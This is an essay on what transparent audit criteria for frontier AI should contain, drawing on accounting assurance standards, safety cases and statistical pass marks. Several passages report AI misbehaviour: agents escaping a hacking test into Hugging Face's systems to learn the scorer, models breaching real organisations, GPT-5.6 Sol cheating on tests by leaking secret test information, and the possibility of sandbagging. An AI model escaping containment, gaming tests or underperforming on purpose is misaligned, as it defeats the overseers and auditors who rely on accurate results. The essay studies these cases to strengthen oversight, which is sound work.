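# Transparent audit criteria for frontier AI systems: what they should contain and who should set them

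## What an audit is and what its criteria do

In an audit, an independent party compares a claim, a system or an organisation with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The best-known kind is the financial audit. Shareholders and banks put money into companies whose ledgers they will never see, partly because an outside accountant has examined those ledgers and reported whether the published accounts follow the accounting rules.

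Governments and AI companies have begun to promise or require something similar for frontier AI. The term refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time and, by extension, to the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI-testing organisations, defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art.

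The case for outside auditors begins with unequal access to information. Users, insurers, investors and legislators face the consequences if a model helps a criminal or is stolen, but most of the evidence about those risks sits inside the developer. Some of it has to stay there, because a detailed account of how a safeguard works also helps people who want to defeat it. The developer is also under commercial pressure to release the model. An auditor who can see the private material and has no stake in the company would help with both problems. But the auditor needs criteria to judge the company against, and for frontier AI those are mostly missing.

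### The parts of an audit

Accountants have described the parts of an audit in terms general enough to apply to subjects other than accounts. The main text is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for examining such things as sustainability reports or compliance with a law. The profession calls this wider family of work "assurance" because it is meant to raise the confidence of people who rely on information that somebody else produced.

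Every such engagement has at least three parties: the auditee, who is responsible for the thing under examination; the auditor; and the people who will rely on the report, whom the IAASB calls the intended users. The auditee often hires the auditor, though a legislature or the users themselves can do so instead. The auditor gathers evidence to measure a subject matter against the criteria, then states a conclusion in a written report. In a financial audit, the subject matter is the company's finances, the criteria are the accounting rules, and the evidence includes contracts, invoices and bank confirmations.

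Criteria give auditors a common standard for judging what they find. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription on 1 July, collects $3.6 million up front, and reports all of it as revenue for the year to 31 December. An accountant may feel that this is too much, since the customer has had only six months of service. The finance director answers that the money is in the bank. Without a rule for when to count revenue, they can only offer their opinions. If the rule is that a company counts subscription revenue month by month, as it delivers the service, then it should report six of the thirty-six months, or $0.6 million. The accounts therefore overstate revenue by $3 million, and any other competent accountant would reach the same figure.

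The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company reports and what a proper application of the criteria would give, so without criteria there is no misstatement to find. Any conclusion would then be, in the standard's words, "open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding". The choice of criteria matters as much as their existence. In the IAASB's example, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints that the company resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The same company could do well on the first measure and badly on the second without either auditor having made a mistake.

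Auditors also state how much confidence their conclusion deserves. Under "reasonable assurance", they give a positive opinion. Under "limited assurance", which takes less work, they report only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors work from samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to frontier AI with a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels. Under the IAASB's text, criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable assurance audit are also unsuitable for a limited assurance one, even though the latter requires less evidence.

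### Activities that resemble an audit

People in AI use "audit" loosely for several kinds of work. We can distinguish them using a hypothetical developer's claim that its safeguards stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

An evaluation tests what a model does. For example, researchers might ask it 200 dangerous questions and find that it gives useful answers to four. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on a threshold that must be set separately. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any work that measures or characterises a system or an organisation, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit can draw on both.

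In red-teaming, skilled people try to get past the safeguards as a real attacker would. Computer security has long had the same practice, called penetration testing. Brundage and colleagues point out that a successful break-in shows the defences are weak against attackers of that skill, while a failed one shows much less because a better-equipped attacker might still succeed. A red team's failure to find anything is therefore useful to an auditor only alongside a rule for how much effort is enough and who must make it.

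Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, often shown by a mark that buyers can see. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year. A certificate usually gives only a yes or no, while an audit report can include reservations and reasons. Inspection ordinarily means checking an item or place at a particular moment, as when a food regulator takes random samples of milk. For an auditor, it is one of several procedures, which the IAASB lists alongside recalculation, observation and repeating a procedure independently. An inspector might confirm that the dangerous-question filter is switched on today, while an auditor would also want to know who can switch it off and whether anyone did last month.

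Internal audit causes the most confusion because it shares the name. It is a department (sometimes partly or wholly outsourced) that examines a company's own governance, risk management and controls and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, finance and public bodies. Its great advantage is that it is designed to have continuous access to everything in the company. They argue that it could cover risks that tests of a model miss, such as weak access controls or a safety committee that management can overrule. Brundage and colleagues accept that these departments have some independence from product teams but think they are too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. The two views are compatible,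 because an internal auditor can alert the board to a gap in the safeguards even if the public has no particular reason to believe the board when it says there are none.

Much current AI testing resembles another category that accountants recognise, the "agreed-upon procedures" engagement. The client and the practitioner agree in advance which checks to run, and the practitioner reports the factual findings without an overall conclusion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance. An outside laboratory that runs a fixed set of tests on a new model and reports the scores is doing something similar, though the scores may still be valuable.

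### What makes criteria suitable

The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It separately asks that they be available to the intended users.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps those users make decisions. "The developer published at least ten safety papers this year" is not relevant, because a hospital choosing a model learns nothing from it about how the model will behave. Complete criteria include every factor that could reasonably be expected to change the users' decisions. Criteria are incomplete if they require the public chatbot to refuse to help with cyberattacks but don't cover the unrestricted version that the company's engineers run internally, because the chatbot can pass without anyone examining the riskier system. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness" and list it among the typical ways an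 audit can correctly assess what it examined and still be wrong about the company.

Criteria are reliable if different auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. A requirement that safeguards "withstand determined attack" is unreliable, because one auditor could hire two people for a weekend and another could hire twenty for three months, and both would have followed it. Neutral criteria are free from bias, which rules out a test that lets the developer run its model five times and pick the run that counts.

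Criteria must be understandable to the report's readers. "A score below 0.03 on internal suite R7" might be precise, relevant and fair, but an insurer would not know whether 0.03 is a good score. Criteria must also be available to those readers. A criterion fails this test if the report refers to "the threshold in Annex C" and Annex C belongs to a confidential contract. Publishing the criteria would solve this, but the IAASB also accepts criteria that appear in the audit report itself or that everyone already understands, like measuring time in hours. It also allows criteria that only a restricted group can read, such as the members of an industry association, provided that the report discloses this. A report to the general public could hardly use that exception.

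Vague descriptions of expectations are unsuitable as criteria, which probably rules out a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" unless someone specifies what is appropriate. The qualities that make criteria suitable can also conflict. A fixed list of questions with a fixed pass mark is reliable, but a developer can train its model to pass that list, and the result then loses its relevance. The IAASB leaves it to professional judgment to weigh the qualities in each case.

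If an auditor sees before starting that suitable criteria are lacking, and the client can't fix that, the auditor must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the problem emerges later, the auditor must consider withdrawing, and otherwise must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. The auditor can instead limit the audit to the aspects for which suitable criteria exist. An accountant following these rules would have to refuse a request to report on whether a frontier model "is safe", but could agree to report on whether the company ran every test that its own policy lists, provided nobody could mistake that report for a conclusion that the model is safe.

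### Where frontier AI stands

That narrower question is roughly the one outsiders can ask now, because developers mostly write the documents used to judge them. These documents, called safety frameworks, are published policies on which risks a company tracks, at what thresholds, and with what safeguards. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive standards in existing regulation, which generally requires companies to have some safety and security policy but, depending on the jurisdiction, may not require it to be detailed.

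An audit against a company's own framework establishes whether the company kept its commitments. It also rewards modest commitments, since a firm with a demanding framework can fail while a firm with a loose one passes. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme case of a company whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim, but nobody would learn anything from it. Accountancy guards against this with rules on which criteria are suitable. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to what users need to know and come from law or from a recognised body of experts with a transparent procedure. Criteria designed for one particular engagement get no such presumption, and are unsuitable if the resulting report would mislead its users.

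The terms of third-party testing are also improvised. Testers usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and regulators and the public rarely see their terms on scope, access or the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues report that testers seldom get more than a few weeks and often only days, that companies sometimes don't name them, and that the line between passing and failing is often implicit. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body of independent testers, has published a first standard for such terms, AEF-1. Gomez and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit, tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research looks for scheming and deception, the firm Irregular assesses hacking skill, and developers hold conventional security certificates. They find little evidence that anyone's assurance extends to governance of the whole company or to compliance with its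 safety framework.

Brundage and colleagues find that no set of auditing criteria for frontier AI is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems and would presumably get more business if audits became normal. That gives them a reason to call for audits, but less reason to report that adequate criteria are missing, which is an awkward admission for anyone who offers such tests. Ordinary information security already has mature, widely used standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Comparable standards are missing for the issues specific to AI, including protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), resistance to adversarial prompting, and the level at which a capability becomes dangerous.

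Filling that gap quickly carries a risk, because methods for testing AI are young and detailed criteria written today could lock in bad methods. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want auditors to stay free to choose their own methods and measures, but they also want predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence. The two demands can be compatible, since the IAASB also lets auditors decide which procedures to carry out, and how many, while keeping the criteria fixed. But in AI the choice of test can determine the result, so it is hard to separate methods from criteria, and nobody has yet done so convincingly.

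The question became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) broke out of a hacking test run by OpenAI and into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators to be embedded within AI companies,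 and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026). Embedded evaluators should see far more than those who test from outside, but they will still have to judge whether the company contains its next test well enough. For that, they need a containment standard that people outside the company would recognise.

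## What a criteria set for frontier AI should contain

People who write a containment standard for AI agents have to specify how strong the barriers must be, what harm they should prevent, which systems the standard applies to, and how much leakage is too much. They also have to decide what evidence an auditor must collect and how to score it, how long the conclusion holds, which changes call for a new audit, and what the auditor may claim. Criteria for other risks need the same parts. If one is missing, the company or a lenient auditor can fill it in after seeing the results.

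### Which risks to cover

Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into four categories. Intentional misuse is harm people cause with a model's help, such as fraud or a cyberattack. Unintended system behaviour is damage nobody asked for, as when an agent permanently deletes critical files while tidying a server. Information security covers theft of, and tampering with, customer data and model weights. Emergent social phenomena arise from how people and AI systems interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

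Brundage and colleagues checked their list of harm categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms. The list covered everything except cases outside frontier AI, such as accidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and minor harms, such as invented citations in a machine-learning book. This is decent evidence that the list covers the kinds of harm people have already reported, but past incidents can't show whether it covers harms without precedent. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people hand more analysis to AI, because Brundage and colleagues want audits to focus on harms that follow directly from what a company does or fails to do.

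Brundage and colleagues found that the policies of several developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, cover information security fully but the other three categories only in part. An audit that takes its scope from a company's policy will have the same gaps. The criteria should therefore list all four categories and require the auditor to justify leaving any out.

### Why one model is too small a unit

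Suppose a developer's chatbot passes a well-run test of its hacking ability in March. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", or ways such a finding can be correct and still mislead people about the company.

One is the portfolio blindness described earlier. The developer also supplies a security contractor with a customised version that has fewer refusals, which nobody tested. Another is configuration drift. In April the developer gives the chatbot a web browser and loosens a filter, so the March result is for a configuration no longer in use, even though the weights are the same.

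Safety can also fail to carry over from the parts to the whole. A chatbot might refuse to plan an attack, while an agent program built on it splits the attack into twenty harmless-looking requests and assembles the answers. The whole system can also be safer than the model alone, since strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use. The last error is a mismatch of security boundaries. The public service might have good passwords and monitoring, while the servers that store the weights are poorly protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

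They conclude that auditors should mainly assess the company as a whole, examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters partly because the company may have used computing power it can't account for to build a model it didn't disclose. But auditing a whole company takes much more time and money than testing one product, and a smaller audit is legitimate if its conclusions are equally limited. A workable minimum would be an inventory of every model version in use, with its users, tools and safeguards, so that readers could see how much of the company the auditor examined. In a short audit, the auditor would largely have to trust the inventory, but at the higher AI Assurance Levels, auditors could check it against computing records.

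### Results, procedures and promises

Audit criteria can cover outcomes, how a company works, or whether it does what it said it would. Each type misses something, as the containment problem shows.

An outcome criterion might require that no agent reach an outside system during the audited tests. This is close to what the public cares about, but a company could meet it just because no agent tried to get out. Outcome criteria are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters, since a few weeks of testing will probably not produce one.

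A process criterion might require a second engineer to review the network rules before every test and someone to watch the outgoing traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) are of this type. They give auditors procedures for evaluating whether a model provider has implemented a list of controls. Auditors can use records to check whether a process criterion was met, even when nothing has gone wrong. But the records would show full compliance even if the second engineer approved the same faulty rule every week.

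A promise criterion requires the company to follow its own safety framework. This rewards modest commitments, as described earlier, and lets the company decide which systems the promise covers. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to externally deployed models, and only in some cases to internal ones. The company can also change the promise, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the possibility of updates among the features such policies share. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Most people would want a company to revise its rules after such an incident, but an auditor still has to know which version applied on the day in question and whether the new one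 is stricter. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's framework to minimum standards, which would limit how modest a promise could be.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It can bring together results, procedures and promises. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

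*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it isn't capable enough. It splits the claim into familiar and novel attacks. For familiar attacks, it describes who might attack what and how, uses test tasks that stand in for those attacks, and compares the model's performance with a human baseline. Nobody can write such tests for attacks that haven't been thought of yet, so for these the template relies on evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the case, and will respond effectively. The case therefore combines test outcomes with the developer's processes and promises. It also lists "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might fail to support a claim, which critics can use to decide where to look.

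*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes the template for attaching evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without an argument that connects them. The gap matters because a developer might monitor diligently and still notice a new kind of attack only after it has succeeded.

More broadly, they argue that safety cases for frontier AI depend too much on tests around the time of release. Safety engineers in other industries start building the case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the safety argument. A case that a company writes after it has built the system can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

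Auditors therefore need criteria for the safety case itself. They could check that the argument connects every claim to evidence, that the case covers training and internal use as well as release, and that someone who did not write it has tried to refute it. Without such criteria, the developer chooses the risks, the tests and the reasoning, and the safety case offers only the developer's word that the system is safe.

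### Making a vague claim testable

Before running any tests, two auditors could disagree about what "serious", "help" and "network attacks" mean in the claim that a model "gives no serious help with network attacks". In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to start with a precise, operational definition of what they are measuring. Goemans and colleagues make their definition precise by specifying an attacker, a method and a target. Their example is the risk that a model could let a technical non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.

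An auditor could then build simulated company networks, each with a protected server, and define success as taking control of that server within a fixed time and budget. The model would meet the criterion if the auditor could show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds in under 5% of attempts on held-out networks. The auditor keeps these networks secret so the developer can't prepare the model for them.

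The confidence requirement determines how many attempts the auditor needs. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is exactly 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That value is the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the results, because at any higher rate all *n* attempts would fail less than 5% of the time.

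| Runs | Successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | about 26% |
| 20 | 0 | about 14% |
| 58 | 0 | 5.03% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.95% |
| 60 | 0 | about 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | about 7.7% |
| 93 | 1 | just under 5% |

Ten clean runs are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. This criterion requires at least 59 clean runs. If the model succeeds once in 60 runs, the auditor has to add the chance of exactly one success to the chance of none, and the bound rises to about 7.7%. The model then fails the criterion, although its observed success rate is below 2%.

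A demanding test also fails some models that deserve to pass. A model with a true success rate of 1% would succeed at least once in 59 runs, and so fail the test, about 45% of the time. The auditor can reduce this error with a larger test. If the criterion allows up to four successes in 181 runs, the same model passes about 96% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 5% still has less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing. Someone has to pay for the extra runs, so the criteria should set the number of runs in advance.

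The auditor must also keep to that number. Suppose an auditor plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 after seeing one success, because one success is acceptable in 93 runs. A model with a true success rate of 5% would pass this two-stage procedure about 7.5% of the time, so the auditor could no longer claim 95% confidence.

The auditor also needs to check that the runs are independent. Sixty runs might consist of ten attempts on each of six networks. If the model always gets the same result on a given network, the repeats add no information and the auditor has only six independent results. Six clean results give an upper bound of about 39%.

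None of this shows that 5% is the right threshold. An attacker using a model that succeeds in 4% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance of getting in at least once in fifty tries. For attacks that are easy to repeat, 5% may be far too high. Goemans and colleagues state their top-level threshold in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for the overall risk. They leave the acceptable level of risk to a separate judgment that weighs the benefits. A number can still be useful as the pass mark for a single test.

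### What more runs cannot fix

The upper bound describes the model's success rate under the test's conditions, which depend first on elicitation, meaning improving the model's prompts, tools and settings to get its best performance. Sixty runs without a success give an upper bound of 4.9% whether the prompt is clumsy or written by an expert. The International Network warns that evaluators can significantly misjudge a model's abilities if they elicit them badly. The criteria should set a minimum elicitation effort, including which tools the model gets and whether the safeguards are off.

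The tasks may also be unrealistic. A simulated network might have no employees to trick and no security team watching, which could make it harder or easier to break into than a real one. The criterion also replaces the original claim, which was about help, with a test of what the model does alone. A model that can't complete an attack might still solve the one step that a human attacker can't. Goemans and colleagues call this kind of replacement "substitution" and require a supporting claim that the tasks represent real attacks. Experiments that compare people working with and without the model would measure help more directly.

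Finally, the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does so in every run, more runs only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. METR (2026) observed that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was fairly easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. It added that nobody can check this in a traditional pre-release test without deep access to internal systems.

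NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) accepts that evaluators can't turn some requirements into testable criteria. The requirement that a model not sandbag may be one of them for now. The criteria can at least require the auditor to look for signs of sandbagging and report what remains uncertain.

### How a scoring rule can decide the result

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about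 the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR worked out the time horizon under three different rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

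METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, because its test suite has few tasks long enough to measure such a capable model. Five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The rule for scoring cheating also changes how the model compares with its competitors. If cheating counts as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counts as success, it is far above both.

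Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's standard rule but would under the other two. Even under the standard rule, it would need them if the regulator used the upper end of the interval, 40 hours, instead of the central estimate. A 24-hour threshold therefore has to specify both which rule applies and which point in the interval counts.

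The best scoring rule depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do can reasonably count cheating as failure. In a test of hacking ability, that rule could hide the ability the auditor is trying to measure. Suppose the model ignores the simulated network, breaks into the computer that runs the test, and copies the proof of success from there. Counting this as failure would lower the model's hacking score even though it had hacked a more difficult target. The auditor should count such a run as at least a success on the network-attack criterion, and report it separately because it also bears on containment.

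METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be sound, but the case shows why criteria need rules for evidence as well as for scoring. They should specify whether an auditor can rely on the company's own scores when the main test fails, and how thoroughly the auditor must check them first.

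### How long a conclusion lasts and what it may claim

A test result describes a system at a particular time, so auditors need to know which later changes would make it unreliable. METR faced this question when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5-Thinking was unlikely to create the risks of a model automating AI research or copying itself and operating beyond human control. METR therefore checked whether the new model was an incremental change. It concluded that nothing critical to those risks had changed in the model's architecture, its training incentives, or what it could access and do. METR could make this check because its earlier conclusion included the conditions under which it applied.

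Brundage and colleagues want every certification to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and to lapse or be downgraded when these change materially. They would match the timing of checks to the speed of change, so auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitor day-to-day settings automatically. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has already committed to reconsider its own reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

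"Materially" is hard to define. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification, and they warn auditors against overreacting. For the network-attack criterion, the list of triggers could include new weights, new tools, a much larger computing budget per attempt, and any real attack involving the model. A minor change to the prompt might only require the auditor to repeat the 59 runs.

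Finally, the criteria should specify what the audit's conclusion must include. Brundage and colleagues ask for the scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusion with any reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds an explanation of how to interpret the scores and the conditions under which the audit becomes obsolete. These details matter because a conclusion can be accurate and still tell readers very little. In one sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditors spend three weeks on an audit and report that they "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". An auditor could write the same after only ten test runs, all of which the model happened to fail, even if it normally succeeds a quarter of the time.

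A better conclusion would give the numbers and their limits, for example: "In 93 runs on 93 secret networks, with safeguards off, version 4.2 took control of the target once. We are 95% confident that its success rate under these conditions is below 5%. We did not test how much it helps a human attacker, and we cannot rule out that it underperformed deliberately. This conclusion lapses if the company changes the weights or gives the model new tools."

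### The risk of box-ticking

The danger of criteria this detailed is that a company can prepare for the items on the list, and an auditor can work through them without asking whether anything else is wrong. Financial auditors have had the same trouble with procedures that miss wider problems. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that people who have to meet a target start to optimise the measure instead of what it was supposed to measure. They add that traditional standards take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. NIST's drafters keep technical detail out of their proposed standard because the field is moving too fast. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid rules because a case should change with the system.

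But vague criteria are easy to exploit too. Suppose they require only that auditors "adequately test" for hacking ability, and one firm does ten runs while another does sixty. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of showing no successes in the first firm's test, and about a 0.2% chance in the second's. A company that wants a clean report will soon learn to hire the first firm, a practice Brundage and colleagues call opinion shopping. The lenient firm would be hard to discipline because it followed the criteria as written.

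Both dangers are real, but much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear which details the criteria must specify. They should specify anything that someone could manipulate after seeing the results: the minimum number of runs, the confidence level, the treatment of cheating, and the version under test. They can let the auditor choose the simulated networks, prompts and attack tools, which have to change as models and attackers improve. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues mean by durable goals with evolving practices. They also suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before they know the results, so that they can use new methods without changing the rules partway through. A lenient auditor could still register an easy test, so shared minimums are still necessary. Auditors should also have a duty to report any serious problem they find that the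 criteria don't cover.

Nobody has yet tried this at scale in frontier AI, but it could be tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would reveal criteria that are too vague, but it would miss box-ticking, because two auditors who follow the same checklist without thinking will agree. An overseer could detect box-ticking by planting a flaw that the checklist doesn't cover and seeing which auditors find it.

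## What it takes for criteria to be transparent

A pass mark restrains a company only if outsiders can read it before they learn the result. Criteria are transparent when the people who rely on an audit can read them, understand them, and trace them to their authors and reasons. The IAASB already requires that a report's users can obtain and understand the criteria. Tracing goes further, and it matters because a reader can know that a threshold is 5% without knowing who chose it or why.

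One way to test whether criteria are transparent is to give an informed outsider the criteria and the auditor's evidence and ask whether the company passes. The outsider should usually reach the auditor's conclusion, or be able to point to the step where they disagree. The outsider should also be able to say, from the criteria alone, what finding would have made the company fail.

People in AI also use "transparency" for openness about a system, an audit's findings or a company, and any of these can exist without transparent criteria. A developer can let anyone download a model's weights while an auditor judges the model against a private checklist. An auditor can report that "the safeguards are adequate" without publicly defining "adequate". A company can disclose its incidents and safety spending without saying what level of risk would make it stop. The reverse is common in accounting,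 where anyone can read the rules but few people see the ledgers.

Transparent criteria can still be bad. A company might announce that its model passes if it breaks into none of ten test networks, even though a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could get that result by chance. Readers can work this out and object only if the company publishes the rule, not just the fact that the model passed.

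### What outsiders need to see

The earlier example criterion requires showing, with 95% confidence, that a model takes control of fewer than 5% of held-out networks. Developers need the criterion's exact text so they know what to aim for, and auditors need it so they all apply the same rule. If nobody has published the text, the company and its auditor can choose a pass mark after they see the score.

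Legislators and critics also need to know why the threshold is 5%, because the rule's wording doesn't show the reason. The people who set it might have studied real attacks and found that less reliable tools were of little use to criminals, or they might have chosen it because the newest model scored 4%. Whoever revises the criteria in two years will also need the reason to tell whether better attack tools call for a stricter threshold.

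Most readers can't judge the technical reasons for the criteria and have to decide whom to believe, so they need to know who wrote them and what those people stand to gain. A testing firm might require the kind of test it sells, and a developer might propose a threshold its models already meet. Either criterion could still be right, but readers who know about these interests can tell which criteria to check more closely.

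Other auditors and researchers can't repeat a test or compare its results without knowing the methods. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored cheating, so readers would have learned little from a single figure published without the scoring rule.

How to interpret an audit report, or the absence of one, depends on the terms of the auditor's access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three planned levels of access need the company's approval to publish, while those at the upper two do not. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews that need its approval for publication, and five turn out badly. If it approves all the good ones and one of the bad ones, five of the six published reports will be favourable. Readers who know that the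 company can block publication will discount those favourable reports.

Buyers and insurers need a result for every criterion because they worry about different risks. A hospital cares most about wrong answers, while an insurer might care more about stolen model weights. A system could get an overall pass with nine good results and a failure on weight security, and an insurer who saw only the overall result wouldn't know about the failure.

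Finally, the criteria need a dated record of changes. Anyone comparing this year's audit with last year's needs it, because otherwise a company can appear to have improved when its standard was lowered. Investigators also need it after an accident to find out which rule was in force.

### Some hard cases

Suppose a company publishes a safety framework that promises extra safeguards once a model gives "significant" help with cyberattacks, but the number that defines "significant" appears only in an internal document. Although the framework is public, the criterion is not transparent, because outsiders cannot tell which test result would trigger the safeguards. If an auditor saw the number and confirmed that the company applied it, readers would know that the company had kept its promise, but not how strict the promise was.

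Secret test items are less of a problem. A driving test can be fair even though candidates don't know the route, because they know which mistakes will fail them. A criterion that uses secret test networks is still transparent if readers know how the auditor chose the networks, what range of difficulty they cover, how the auditor scores a run, and who outside the company has checked the networks. Otherwise the networks could all be very easy without readers knowing.

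A public rule is harder to judge when only the company can interpret it. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

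METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already passed its own early warning threshold. After METR published a fuller assessment in November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already. Her comment appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

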